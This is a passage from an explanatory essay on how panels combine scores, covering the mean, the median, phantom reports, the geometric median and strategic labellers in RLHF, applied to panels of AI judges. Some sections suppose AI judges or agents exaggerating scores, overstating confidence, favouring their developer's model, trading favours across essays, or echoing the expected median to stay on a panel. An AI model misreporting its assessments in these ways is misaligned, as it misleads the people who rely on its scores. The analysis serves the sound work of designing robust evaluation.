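On a scale from 0 to 1, a single reporter can move the average to any value between *S*/*n* and (*S* + 1)/*n*, a range of width 1/*n*. Four of the five reporters can get exactly the result they want because their targets fall within their ranges. A lone exaggerator has less power on a larger panel. If 99 candid reporters average 0.68, one more reporter can only move the result to between about 0.673 and 0.683.

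Without limits on reports, a lone exaggerator can always move the average to its target, however large the panel is. With the same 99 candid reporters and a target of 0.98, it would report 0.68 + 100 × 0.30 = 30.68. A report that extreme is easy to spot on a scale meant for values between 0 and 1, but reward model scores often have no natural scale to judge them against.

When two reporters with different targets exaggerate and their reports have no limits, there is no equilibrium, because the mean cannot equal both targets at once. Suppose the reporters with targets 0.62 and 0.98 exaggerate and the other three are candid. The low reporter starts with 0.02, the high one responds with 2.78, the low one with −1.78 and the high one with 4.58. Each report is 1.80 further out than the same reporter's previous one, and the mean keeps jumping between 0.62 and 0.98.

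If reports must fall between 0 and 1, the contest soon ends with the low reporter at 0, the high reporter at 1, and a result of 0.62. *The Effect of Strategic Noise in Linear Regression* (2020) proves that averaging on such a scale always has an equilibrium, even if only some reporters are strategic.

### Exaggeration with private information

Reporters rarely know one another's targets exactly. Rausser, Simon and Zhao (2015), in *Rational exaggeration and counter-exaggeration in information aggregation games*, analyse what happens when each reporter has some information the others lack. In one of their examples, a university committee decides how hard to pursue a job candidate. Each member rates a different quality, such as her research or her teaching, and the chair must average the ratings.

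In the model, each of the *n* members learns one component of the candidate's quality, called its *signal*. The signals are independent draws from the same distribution, and the true value is their mean. Each member also has a *lean*, a fixed amount by which it wants the result to exceed or fall short of the true value. Every member knows everyone's lean, and the leans are all different and add up to zero. A member's target is the true value plus its lean. It doesn't know this target exactly because it has seen only one component of the candidate's quality. Its loss is the squared distance between the result and this target. All members report at the same time, and the reports must stay within fixed limits.

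A member's best response is to make the expected result equal its expected target. Ignoring the limits, this gives

report = signal + *n* × lean + sum of E(signal − report) over the other members

where E stands for the expected value. The term *n* × lean is the member's exaggeration. The last term is *counter-exaggeration*, which offsets the distortion that the member expects from the others.

For example, two members might have signals that are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, with leans of +0.1 and −0.1. If reports have no limits, the first member adds 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 to its signal to raise the average by 0.1. The second subtracts 0.4, which is 0.2 to cancel the first member's addition and 0.2 to lower the average by 0.1. The first member then adds 0.6 instead, the second subtracts 0.8, and so on without end. Rausser and colleagues call this a tug-of-war and prove that it has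 no equilibrium in which each member's report is a fixed function of its signal.

Limiting reports to between 0 and 1 stops the escalation. The first member now reports its signal plus 0.63, capped at 1, and the second reports its signal minus 0.63, with a floor of 0. If each member shifts its report by *s*, the limits reduce the shift by *s*²/2 on average. In equilibrium this reduction must equal 2 × 0.1, so *s* = √0.4 ≈ 0.63. Only 0.20 of the shift is exaggeration, and the remaining 0.43 is counter-exaggeration. Although the first member wants the result to be only 0.1 too high, it reports 1 whenever its signal is above 0.37.

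### What is lost at the limits

Rausser and colleagues prove that every game of this kind has exactly one equilibrium, in which at most one member's reports never hit a limit. If one member has no lean, the others form pairs with equal and opposite leans, and the limits are symmetric and at least as wide as the range of signals, then only the member with no lean reports its signal truthfully.

In this model, misreporting does harm only when reports bunch at the limits, because the members otherwise expect it and offset it. In the two-member example, the distortions cancel on average, so the expected result equals the expected true value. But reports at a limit carry less information. Someone who knows the members' biases can infer from a report of 0.80 that the first member's signal was 0.17, but can infer from a report of 1 only that the signal was at least 0.37. As a result, the mean of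 the reports has a root-mean-square error of about 0.15, even though both members saw their components perfectly.

Rausser and colleagues find that stricter limits on reports do not help in symmetric games, even though they rule out wild reports. If the limits are narrower than the range of signals, some members cannot report what they saw, and widening the limits benefits everyone. Once the limits cover the full range of signals, widening them further changes nothing. If the limits in the two-member example are widened to −1 and 2, each member shifts its report by 1.63 instead of 0.63, and the result for every pair of signals is the same as before.

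When targets are known and lopsided, widening the limits on reports can change the result by moving the phantom reports. If the five reporters from the first example can report anything from −1 to 2, the phantom reports are −0.4, 0.2, 0.8 and 1.4, and the result rises from 0.66 to 0.70, the plain median of the targets. Widening the scale further doesn't change the result. Tightening the limit on one side can move the result towards the other side. If the maximum report is 0.8 and the minimum is still 0, the phantom reports are 0.16, 0.32, 0.48 and 0.64, and the result falls from 0.66 to 0.64.

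Rausser and colleagues also consider private-information games with a lower limit but no effective upper limit, as with prices. In these games, the member with the highest lean gets its preferred result on average. All the others, including those whose leans are almost as high, under-report to counteract that member's extreme reports.

In symmetric games, members with larger leans do worse, and increasing the lean of one member and its counterpart in the opposing faction hurts everyone. Greater differences within a faction can help or hurt, depending on how large the leans already are. Suppose the extreme members of each faction become more extreme and the moderates more moderate, while the faction's average lean stays the same. The result becomes less accurate if all the leans are small to begin with, but more accurate if every member except the neutral one already has a large lean.

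### Why larger panels can know less

As a panel grows, each member's share of the result shrinks, so a member has to exaggerate more to have the same effect. This exaggeration works against the usual gain in accuracy from adding independent reporters. With two members, a lean of 0.1 led to a shift of 0.63. On a symmetric panel of five with leans of −0.10, −0.05, 0, 0.05 and 0.10, the member with a lean of 0.10 reports 1 whatever its signal.

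In an earlier version of the paper, *Rational Exaggeration in Information Aggregation Games*, Rausser, Simon and Zhao (2008) prove that almost every member eventually reaches a limit as the panel grows. Members with extreme leans get there first, and the moderates follow. The result approaches a constant that depends on the leans and the limits, not on what anyone observed, so a very large panel could return nearly the same score for excellent and terrible work.

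The 2015 paper contains a more encouraging finding. If the true value has *N* components and nobody has examined some of them, adding a member to examine one more makes the result more accurate, even if that member exaggerates. This is compatible with the earlier finding because it assumes leans smaller than the range of signals divided by 4*N*, and members with such small leans still reveal something about what they saw. With signals between 0 and 1 and ten components, the leans must be below 0.025.

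### Which assumptions fit AI models

All these results assume that reporters care only about how close the combined score is to their target, not about reporting accurately or protecting their reputation. An AI judge trained to match human scores may have no target for the combined score, and so no reason to exaggerate. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a setting where a reason is easier to see, in which several AI agents state how confident they are in their answers and a coordinator uses these statements to decide which answers receive attention. An agent that overstates its confidence can then take attention away from an agent with a better answer.

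The theory also assumes that reporters know a lot. In Renault and Trannoy's model they know all the targets, and in Rausser and colleagues' model they know all the leans and the distribution of signals. An AI judge often sees only the work and the rubric, and may not know that other judges exist or how their scores will be combined. Of the theory's assumptions, this one probably fits current panels worst. But a reporter can do well with much less knowledge. Most best responses are at an end of the scale, so a judge that correctly guesses only whether the result will be above or below its target can usually report 0 or 1 and lose little.

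Even well-informed reporters may not reach an equilibrium. The five reporters in the first example reached one because they moved in turn. If they start from their targets and all switch to their best responses at the same time, the mean goes from 0.74 to 0.504, 0.92, 0.22 and 1.00, and then alternates between 0.18 and 1.00 forever, because each reporter is responding to reports that the others are about to change. AI judges that see the last round's scores and revise their own simultaneously could cycle in the same way, unless they anticipate one another's changes.

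Finally, the theory assumes that reporters calculate correctly. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) tested AI agents on a related task, in which a fixed procedure pairs participants according to the preferences they report. Under two strategyproof procedures, the agents mostly told the truth. Under the "Boston" procedure, which is not strategyproof, the agents could manipulate the outcome when they knew everyone's preferences and the number of places. Under a more complicated procedure called EADA, they also misreported, but this often got them worse matches. AI models may find averaging easier to exploit, because calculating the best report takes only a multiplication and a subtraction, but the experiment did not test it.

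## What the median protects against and what it costs

Under the median, no reporter can gain by exaggerating, whatever the others report. *Pure Nash Equilibria under the Affine Mechanism* finds that extreme exaggeration is inevitable under the mean. But the median offers little protection against a small bias, and it discards information that the mean would use.

### Why exaggeration does not pay

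Suppose an odd number of reporters have single-peaked preferences. Fix the other reports at any values, and let *M* be the median when a reporter with target *t* reports *t*. There are three cases:

- If *t* = *M*, the reporter already has the result it wants.
- If *t* > *M*, any other report of *M* or more leaves the median at *M*. A report below *M* either leaves the median where it is or lowers it, which takes it further from *t*.
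- If *t* < *M*, any other report of *M* or less leaves the median at *M*, and a report above *M* can only raise it, again away from *t*.

Caragiannis and colleagues apply this argument to occupants voting on their building's temperature. The argument holds whatever the other reporters do, so a reporter can find its best report without knowing anything about them. Under the mean, the best report, *nt* − *S*, depends on *S*, the sum of the other reports.

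However, the median gives reporters only a weak reason to be truthful. If four reporters submit 0.62, 0.66, 0.70 and 0.98, the fifth can move the median only between 0.66 and 0.70. If its target is 0.74, reporting 0.74 gives a median of 0.70, but so does reporting 0.71 or 1. *Robust Multi-agent Counterfactual Prediction* (2019), which analyses groups of 11, points out that people lose little by misreporting under the median, especially if their targets are extreme, because one report rarely decides the result. It also considers a scheme that keeps the mean but charges each participant for the loss its report causes the others. Truth-telling is then optimal under the mean too, but only for reporters that care about the charge.

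When a panel has an even number of members, the median is usually taken as the midpoint of the two middle reports, which reporters can manipulate. One remedy is to add a fixed number, chosen in advance, to the reports and take the median of the full set. If the reports are 0.62, 0.66, 0.70 and 0.74, adding 0.68 gives a median of 0.68, and adding 0.5 gives 0.66. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that if the reports come from a symmetric distribution, adding a fixed number is at least as accurate as using the lower or upper median, even if the number is badly chosen.

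### Moulin's theorem

The fixed number is a phantom report, and Hervé Moulin proved that phantom reports generate all the reasonable strategyproof rules. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, considers rules that ask each reporter only for its target. He requires them to be strategyproof, to treat all reporters alike and to be efficient, which here means that the result is never below the lowest report or above the highest. The rules that meet these conditions are exactly those of the form

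result = median of the *n* reports and *n* − 1 phantom reports

where the designer fixes the phantom reports before seeing any scores, and may put them at the ends of the scale. The table applies five such rules to the targets 0.62, 0.66, 0.70, 0.74 and 0.98.

| Phantom reports | Rule | Result | Reports of 0.7 or more needed for a result of 0.7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | Median | 0.70 | 3 |
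| 1, 1, 1, 1 | Highest report | 0.98 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1, 1 | Second-highest report | 0.74 | 2 |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | Evenly spaced phantoms | 0.66 | 4 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | The value nearest 0.5 within the range of the reports | 0.62 | 5 |

The last column describes these rules another way, as a series of votes on whether the result should be at least 0.1, at least 0.2 and so on, each with its own quota. Under the median, every quota is a simple majority. With evenly spaced phantoms, the quota rises with the proposed score. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) shows how Moulin's phantoms relate to such descriptions in terms of winning coalitions.

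The theorem excludes the mean and the trimmed mean, so a designer cannot average even a few middle reports without giving someone a possible reason to misreport. Miller (2026), in *The Limits of Tolerance*, finds a similar restriction when each report is a range. One of his examples is a developer who asks evaluators which political slants are acceptable in a language model's answers. Taking the median of the lower limits and the median of the upper limits is strategyproof, but averaging the limits with equal weights is not. For the ranges 1–6, 2–3 and 4–5, the medians give 2–5.

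A strategyproof rule can still let a single wild report set the result, as picking the highest report does. *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces* (Jia 2026) adds the condition that no single reporter can move the result without limit. It also requires that adding the same amount to every report adds that amount to the result, which rules out phantoms at fixed points along the scale. For single scores, the only strategyproof rules that meet both conditions are those that pick the report at a fixed rank other than the lowest or highest. On a panel of three, the median is the only such rule.

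All of this depends on single-peaked preferences. If reporters can have any preferences over three or more possible results, then by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a strategyproof rule under which every result can win must let one reporter decide. The median itself can reward misreporting, even in simple cases. Suppose a judge wants a clear verdict and likes 0.9 best, 0.1 second best and 0.5 least. If the other four judges report 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, a report of 0.9 gives a median of 0.5. Reporting 0.1 instead gives a median of 0.1, which the judge prefers.

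### Truthful reports of biased targets

A strategyproof rule gets assessors to report their targets, the final scores they want, which may differ from the truth. The teacher assessed her pupil's essay at 0.74, when its true value was 0.70, but wanted a final score of 0.80. She reported 0.95 when she expected the committee to average. Under the median, she has no reason to report more than 0.80, but she also has no reason to report her actual assessment of 0.74.

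If three of five committee members have targets that are 0.10 too high, the median is likely to be too high as well, even though nobody has exaggerated. The rule can't correct this because it receives only the targets. It also can't correct for the bias of a judge that wants its developer's model to score as high as possible. That judge's target is 1, so a report of 1 is truthful by the theory's standard.

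### How far corrupt reports can move the median

The median limits the damage from bad reports whatever their cause, whether a parser entered a false zero, a judge has a severe bias or someone is trying to sabotage the panel. Suppose two of nine reporters are corrupt. The median is the fifth-lowest of the nine reports. If both corrupt reports are at the top, the median is the fifth-lowest of the seven honest reports, and if both are at the bottom, it is the third-lowest. Otherwise, it stays between those two honest reports.

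With honest reports of 0.60, 0.64, 0.67, 0.70, 0.72, 0.75 and 0.81, two corrupt reporters can move the median of all nine reports only between 0.67 and 0.72, but they can move the mean anywhere from 0.54 to 0.77.

This protection depends on the honest reports being close together. Suppose instead that three honest reporters submit 0.3 and four submit 0.8. The third honest report is then 0.3 and the fifth is 0.8, so the corrupt pair can move the median anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8, while they can move the mean only from 0.46 to 0.68. The median can therefore be easier to manipulate than the mean when the scale has fixed ends and the panel is divided.

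More generally, if *k* of *n* reporters are corrupt and *n* is odd, the median stays between the honest reports with ranks (*n* + 1)/2 − *k* and (*n* + 1)/2. On a panel of nine with four corrupt reporters, the median stays within the range of the five honest reports, but it can be as low as the lowest or as high as the highest. If five reporters are corrupt, they can move the median without limit.

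*When does the Tukey median work?* (2020) expresses the same idea through the *maximum bias*, the furthest a given share of corrupted data can move an estimate. The maximum bias becomes infinite at the breakdown point. As the panel grows, the breakdown point approaches one half for the median and zero for the mean. *Asymptotic Breakdown Point Analysis for a General Class of Minimum Divergence Estimators* (2023) calls this limiting value the *asymptotic* breakdown point and traces the idea to Hodges (1967) and Hampel (1971).

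A high breakdown point guarantees only that the error stays finite. An estimate can be badly wrong long before it breaks down, and on a scale from 0 to 1 every error is finite anyway. For a panel of judges, it is more useful to know how far a realistic bias moves the result.

### Small biases and large ones

Suppose a fifth of a large panel has a bias of *b*, and everyone's reports also have random errors that follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The mean moves by 0.2 × *b*. The median moves to the value *m* that has half of all reports below it:

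0.8 × Φ(*m*) + 0.2 × Φ(*m* − *b*) = 0.5

Here Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *x*. *High-dimensional robust precision matrix estimation* (2015) uses a more general version of this set-up, in which the contaminated share can have any distribution.

The table gives the shifts. It also gives approximate mean squared errors for a panel of 25 with five biased members, counting both the shift and the random error.

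| Bias *b* | Shift of the mean | Shift of the median | Squared error of the mean, 25 reporters | Squared error of the median, 25 reporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.098 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 0.32 | 4.04 | 0.18 |

The median depends only on how many reports are on each side of it. Once nearly all the biased reports are above the median, raising them further has almost no effect on it. As *b* grows, the median therefore approaches about 0.32, the value of *m* at which 0.8 × Φ(*m*) = 0.5. This value is above 62.5% of the unbiased reports.

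When the bias is small, the biased reports stay mixed in with the others. Many are near the middle of the panel, so even a slight upward push moves some of them from below the middle to above it. With *b* = 0.5, the median moves almost as far as the mean, and its larger random error makes it the worse choice for the panel of 25. For that panel, the two rules perform equally well at a bias of roughly 1.5 standard deviations.

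If the judges' random errors have a standard deviation of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, a bias of 10 standard deviations, or 0.5, moves the mean by 0.10 but the median by only 0.016. A bias of 0.025 moves both by about 0.005, which could still change the order in a close ranking.

Adding reporters does not remove these shifts if the new reporters are biased as often as the old ones. With *b* = 0.5 and 100 reporters, the median has a random error of about 0.13 and a shift of 0.098. With 10,000 reporters, the random error falls to about 0.013, but the shift is still 0.098.

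*Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (2024) shows that if the corrupt share ε is below one fifth, the median's squared error is at most a constant times σ²(1/*n* + ε²). Only the first term shrinks as the panel size *n* grows. No other rule can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor in the worst case, so the remaining error comes from the corrupted data rather than a poor choice of rule.

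The protection also weakens quickly as the biased share approaches half. In a very large panel, a bias of any size can move the median by at most 0.14 standard deviations if a tenth of the reporters share it, 0.57 if three tenths do, 0.97 if four tenths do and 2.06 if 49% do. If more than half share a bias, there is no limit to how far it can move the median. How many of the reporters share a bias therefore matters more than the size of the panel, and AI models do share biases.

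### The cost in precision and information

When errors are normal and nobody is biased, the median of a large panel has about π/2 ≈ 1.57 times the variance of the mean. Caragiannis and colleagues consider this increase small. A panel using the median therefore needs about 57% more reporters to be as precise as one using the mean. The ratio is lower for small panels, at about 1.35 for three reporters and 1.43 for five. The median's disadvantage can also disappear if reporters occasionally make very large random errors, because these harm the mean much more.

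The median is less accurate when opinions are lopsided and the designer wants their average. Suppose 51% of a large panel reports 0 and 49% reports 1. The mean is 0.49, but the median is 0. Caragiannis and colleagues show that for reports between 0 and 1, the median's worst-case squared error approaches 1/4 as the panel grows. The best strategyproof rules reduce that worst-case error to 1/16.

Evenly spaced phantoms achieve 1/16. They return about 0.49 in the example, and the bounds on strategic averaging imply an error of at most 0.25 on a large panel. But no strategyproof rule is more accurate than the median in every case. If five reports are 0.90, 0.91, 0.92, 0.93 and 0.94, evenly spaced phantoms return 0.90, the lowest report. If a parser then replaces 0.90 with a zero, the result falls to 0.80, while the median stays at 0.92.

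The median's second drawback is that it can ignore a few members who know more than the rest of the panel. Suppose two of nine judges discover that a paper's main source is fabricated and report 0.1, while the other seven report 0.8. The median is 0.8, as it would be if the two judges were broken or sabotaging the result, because the rule uses only the scores. The mean is 0.64, which is at least a sign that something may be wrong.

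Asking assessors for more than a score can recover some of this information. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) studies votes on whether to accept an alternative. Voters report what they have observed and predict how others will report. The rule accepts the alternative if more voters report favourable evidence than the median prediction. If more than half of the voters are truthful, the rest cannot move this threshold outside the range of honest predictions. The method requires voters who can predict one another well, which is a strong assumption for AI judges that see only the work and the rubric.

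### When an average does better

The proof of strategyproofness takes each reporter's target as fixed. But a judge that checked only the citations might want a lower score if it learned that another judge had found a fatal flaw in the argument. Gershkov, Kleiner and colleagues (2022), in *Voting with Interdependent Values*, describe such targets with the formula

target = γ × own signal + (1 − γ) × mean of the others' signals

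where a signal is what a reporter has observed for itself. If γ = 1, the others' signals are irrelevant and the median's guarantee holds. If γ = 1/*n*, everyone has the same target, the mean of all the signals.

In that second case, the mean is ideal. Suppose three reporters have signals of 0.30, 0.80 and 0.85. If they all report their signals, the mean is 0.65, which is what each of them wants, so none has a reason to misreport. The median is 0.80, which none of them wants.

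Most panels are probably somewhere in between. *Collective Decisions with Interdependent Valuations* (Grüner and Kiel, 2001) compares the mean and the median for different degrees of interdependence, with the council of the European Central Bank as one application. Rosar (2007) concluded in *Essays in mechanism design* that a designer should never disregard the most extreme positions but should limit how far any one member can move the decision.

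Rosar (2015) proves in *Continuous decisions by a committee* that the average beats the median if the designer chooses the best set of allowed reports. This holds for any number of reporters and any degree of interdependence, but the proof assumes that the reporters' private information is uniformly distributed and that the designer wants to maximise the group's total welfare. For large groups, the result extends to a general class of other distributions.

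A simple case shows why restricting the reports helps. Suppose a large panel's targets are independent and equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, each reporter knows only its own target, and the designer wants the mean target. If reporters can submit anything from 0 to 1, nearly all those with targets above 0.5 report 1 and nearly all those with targets below 0.5 report 0. These reports are too extreme, since reporters that submit 1 have an average target of only 0.75.

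The designer can correct this by allowing only reports from 0.25 to 0.75. Nearly everyone still reports a limit, but each limit now matches the average target of the reporters who choose it. With 100 reporters, the average of the reports is typically about 0.014 from the mean target, compared with about 0.029 for both the median and the average without the tighter limits.

Tighter limits help in this example but not in the symmetric games studied by Rausser and colleagues, because the two models make different assumptions about what participants know. In their model, members know one another's leans and counter-exaggerate, so the distortions already cancel on average. In this example, reporters know nothing about one another's targets, and the designer's limits correct the distortions.

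Rosar's result therefore does not show that an ordinary average on the full scale beats the median. The designer also needs to know roughly how the reporters' information is distributed. If the targets in the example were all between 0.8 and 1, everyone would report 0.75 and the average would be lower than every target. The designer can use the median without knowing this distribution. The user of an AI panel usually wants the rule that comes closest to the true value, which may not be the rule that maximises the welfare of the panel's members.

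Interdependent targets also limit the median. Gershkov and colleagues prove that if reporters can misstate the strength of their signals, no rule can always select the option that a majority would choose if all the signals were public. A median rule can still select the option that a majority would choose when each reporter knows only its own signal, but this may be a different option.

### Other scores, allies and later rounds

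The guarantee covers one reporter and one score. A reporter may have incentives beyond that score, such as staying on the panel. Suppose a developer keeps only the judges whose scores are usually close to the panel's median. A judge that assesses an answer at 0.90 but expects a median of 0.70 now has a reason to report 0.70. Its report is no longer independent evidence, and the panel appears to agree more than it does.

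Reporters can also trade favours across scores. Suppose three judges score essays X and Y. Their targets are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4 for X, and 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4 for Y, so both medians are 0.5. The first judge cares mostly about X, and the second cares mostly about Y. If each reports 0.9 on both essays, both medians rise to 0.9. Each accepts a worse score on one essay to get the score it wants on the essay it cares about, which it could not have done alone. Rules that score several criteria at once face further problems of this kind.

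A coalition that cares only about one score cannot make all its members better off under the median. To raise the result, at least one member whose target is at or below the median has to report a higher value, which moves the result further from that member's target. Lowering the result likewise hurts a member whose target is at or above the median. But a coalition can succeed if its members compensate one another or if one party controls them all. If the targets are 0.62, 0.66, 0.70, 0.74 and 0.98, a party that controls the reporter with target 0.70 can raise the median from 0.70 to 0.74 by making that reporter submit 1.

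Even a well-meaning intermediary may do this. *Mechanism Design with Strategic Mediators* (2015) studies intermediaries that report on behalf of several people and want only to minimise the total distance between the result and those people's targets. Suppose one intermediary represents people with targets of 0, 0.6 and 0.6, and two other people report 0.1 and 0.5 for themselves. The median of the five targets is 0.5, and the total distance for the intermediary's group is 0.7. If the intermediary reports 1 in place of 0, the median becomes 0.6 and the total falls to 0.6, but the false report leaves the person with target 0 further from the result, at a distance of 0.6 instead of 0.5.

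The median removes any gain from exaggerating in the last round, but a judge can still gain by exaggerating in an earlier round if the others revise their targets after seeing the scores. Suppose five judges publish their scores, revise them and then take the median of the revised scores. In the second round, four of them move their targets a quarter of the way to the first-round mean, while the fifth, whose target is 0.74, doesn't move. If everyone is truthful in the first round, the mean is 0.74 and the final median is 0.71. If the fifth judge reports 1 in the first round, the mean rises to 0.792 and the final median to 0.723, which is closer to that judge's target.

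The way a system summarises the first round can make this easier. In *How Aggregation Functions in Mass-Deliberation Systems Can Incentivize Extremes*, Behrens, Kistner and colleagues (2025) hypothesise that some summaries reward extreme opinions. In their example, 27 people state their preferred room temperatures, and the system displays three representative values chosen to minimise squared distances. Truthful reports give 15°C, 25°C and 35°C. If one person who prefers 32°C claims to want 55°C, the display changes to about 17.9°C, 32.8°C and 55°C, so that person's real preference now looks like the middle ground. When the system minimises ordinary distances instead, the same lie gives 15°C, 25°C and 36°C. The example is a calculation and doesn't show whether people would drift towards the displayed middle. A panel can avoid the problem by collecting every judge's final score before showing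 any.

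## Rules for several criteria and for learned rewards

Many panels score several criteria at once, such as accuracy and clarity. The median's protection against exaggeration does not automatically extend to these panels, because it depends on there being a middle report. Reports on a single scale can be ordered from lowest to highest, but a report of 0.9 for accuracy and 0.3 for clarity is neither higher nor lower than one of 0.4 for accuracy and 0.8 for clarity.

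### Two ways to extend the median

Suppose three judges score an answer, and two of them notice a serious error.

| | Accuracy | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Judge B | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Judge C | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Mean | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Geometric median | 0.158 | 0.50 |

The *coordinate-wise median* takes the median of each criterion separately. The *geometric median* is the point with the smallest total straight-line distance to the reports, plotted with accuracy on one axis and clarity on the other. With a single criterion, both are the ordinary median.

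If every report pulls the result towards itself with the same force, however far away it is, the geometric median is the point where the pulls cancel. In the example, symmetry puts it at a clarity of 0.5. Judge C pulls towards higher accuracy with a force of 1, so A and B must each contribute a force of 1/2 in the opposite direction. This happens when their pulls are at 60° to the accuracy axis, which gives an accuracy of 0.1 + 0.1/√3 ≈ 0.158.

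The coordinate-wise median is strategyproof if each judge prefers any change that moves one criterion closer to the judge's target and leaves the others the same. Once B and C have reported, A can move accuracy only between 0.1 and 1.0, and clarity only between 0.5 and 0.6. The possible results form a rectangle, and a truthful report gives the point in it closest to A's target on both criteria. This holds even if a judge cares more about one criterion than another.

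The argument fails if the score a judge wants on one criterion depends on the score for another. Suppose a judge's target is 0.8 for both accuracy and clarity, but it mainly wants the two final scores to be close together. The other two judges both report 0.2 for accuracy, and they report 0.3 and 0.8 for clarity. If the first judge reports truthfully, the final scores are 0.2 for accuracy and 0.8 for clarity. It can lower the clarity score to 0.3 by reporting 0.3, and it prefers that result. Two judges can also trade favours across criteria, as they could across two essays.

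The coordinate-wise median has two other drawbacks. First, its result depends on the choice of axes. If the designer takes the medians of the sum and the difference of the two scores and then converts back, the accuracy in the example becomes 0.20 instead of 0.10. Second, its result can make no sense. In an example from *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median*, three voters divide a budget, and each wants to spend all of it on a different item. The coordinate-wise median gives every item nothing, while the geometric median gives each a third of the budget.

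### Why the geometric median resists outliers but not strategy

If judge C reported an accuracy of 1,000 instead of 1.0, the geometric median would not move, because C's pull would have the same direction and strength. The geometric median has a breakdown point of one half for the same reason. If a minority of corrupt reports moved it very far away, the honest reports would all pull it back in nearly the same direction and outweigh the minority.

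A judge can still gain by changing the direction of its pull. Judge A's target is 0.115 away from the geometric median. If A reports 0.05 for accuracy and 0.22 for clarity, the result moves to about 0.18 and 0.47, which is 0.107 away from A's target. A accepts a slightly worse accuracy score to get a better clarity score.

This gain is about 7%, and *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* describes a similar case with a gain of about 15%. It also proves that, in general, there is no limit to the factor by which a voter can reduce its distance from the result. But the largest gains require the voter's target to be very precisely positioned. They arise when the other voters disagree mainly along one dimension, and the best misreport then exaggerates that dimension. If everyone responds this way, the reports become more polarised and the incentive to misreport grows.

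For large panels with randomly drawn reports and at least five criteria, the paper does find a limit on the gain, which depends on how evenly the total distance curves upwards in different directions around the result. If the curvature is equal in all directions, the possible gain disappears as the panel grows. Rescaling the criteria before taking the geometric median can make the curvature more even, but finding the right scales is an unsolved problem in general.

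### The best strategyproof rule

The geometric median minimises the total distance to the reports, so it is a benchmark for strategyproof rules. In the example, the total distance is 1.073 for the geometric median and 1.100 for the coordinate-wise median, a ratio of 1.025. Jia asks which strategyproof rule has the smallest worst-case ratio, assuming that each reporter cares only about the straight-line distance between its target and the result.

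For three or more reporters and any number of criteria, the best strategyproof rule that treats all reporters alike is the coordinate-wise median. Its ratio never exceeds √(6√3 − 8) ≈ 1.55, and no strategyproof rule can guarantee a lower ratio for all numbers of reporters and criteria.

The proof first shows that any serious competitor can be reduced to a rule that picks the report at a fixed rank along each of a set of perpendicular axes. Suppose such a rule picks the second-lowest of five reports on every axis. Reversing an axis makes the rule pick the second-highest on that axis, without changing its worst-case ratio. The points picked by all the reversed versions are the corners of a box that contains the coordinate-wise median. Total distance is convex, so it cannot be greater at the median than at the worst corner.

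A rule that treats reporters unequally can do better than the coordinate-wise median. With four reporters and at least three criteria, counting one reporter's scores twice gives a worst-case ratio of about 1.41, compared with at least 1.49 for the median. This advantage disappears as the number of reporters grows.

### Learning a reward from people's choices

Developers often infer rewards from comparisons instead of asking for scores. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people called labellers choose one answer from each pair they are shown. Developers usually fit a reward model to these choices and use it to train the AI system. Labellers cannot exaggerate in a single choice, but they can distort the pattern of their choices.

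Pooling the choices of people with different preferences works implicitly like a Borda count, an election rule that gives each option one point for every option ranked below it on each ballot. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that this can give labellers a reason to misreport their preferences. Suppose three labellers rank three answers X, Y, Z, and two rank them Y, X, Z. X wins by 8 points to 7. If the two who prefer Y falsely rank X last, Y wins by 7 points to 6.

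Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, analyse labellers who misreport in this way. Each answer has measurable features, such as detail and warmth. A labeller's reward from an answer is the sum of these features, each multiplied by the labeller's weight for it. Labellers want the trained system to give answers that earn them a high reward, and do not care whether the reward model is accurate. A labeller misreports by making its choices as if it had different weights. The developers want to maximise the labellers' average reward.

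For example, suppose labeller 1 cares only about detail and labeller 2 only about warmth. Answer P has 0.5 of each, while answer Q has 0.75 of detail and no warmth. The total reward is 1 for P and 0.75 for Q, so a standard method picks P. If labeller 1 pretends to dislike warmth as much as it likes detail, the apparent totals become 0.5 for P and 0.75 for Q. The method then picks Q, and labeller 1's own reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The same misreporting also works against a method that maximises the reward of the worst-off labeller.

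The damage can be much greater. Suppose nine labellers each put a weight of 1/9 on detail, and a tenth puts a weight of 1 on warmth. Answer P scores 0.99 on detail and 0 on everything else. Answer Q scores 0.1 on warmth and 0.995 on a third feature that nobody cares about. If the tenth labeller claims to care only about the third feature, with a weight of 1, Q's apparent total is 0.995, which beats P's 0.99. The tenth labeller gains 0.1, while the other nine together lose 0.99. This is a worst case because it requires an answer rich in an irrelevant feature and a labeller who can claim a preference as strong as those of the other nine combined.

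Making the method strategyproof can do just as much harm. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with *k* labellers, any strategyproof method can end up with only 1/*k* of the best possible total reward. Suppose each of ten labellers values a different favourite answer at 1, the same second choice at 0.99, and every other answer at almost nothing. The second choice has a total of 9.9. But by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a strategyproof method must either follow one labeller, for a total of about 1, or always choose between the same two answers, which may both be bad. Choosing at random does not remove the problem.

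### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

To avoid this limit, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that a system's features can vary independently, so a detailed system can be either warm or cold. The best system for a given set of weights then maximizes each feature with a positive weight and minimizes each feature with a negative one. Deciding on each feature becomes a vote between more and less, and a median works well for such a vote.

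Their algorithm, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has five steps:

1. Estimate each labeller's weights separately, by finding the weights that make its choices most likely. These are its maximum likelihood estimates, or MLEs.
2. Put a margin of error around each labeller's estimates.
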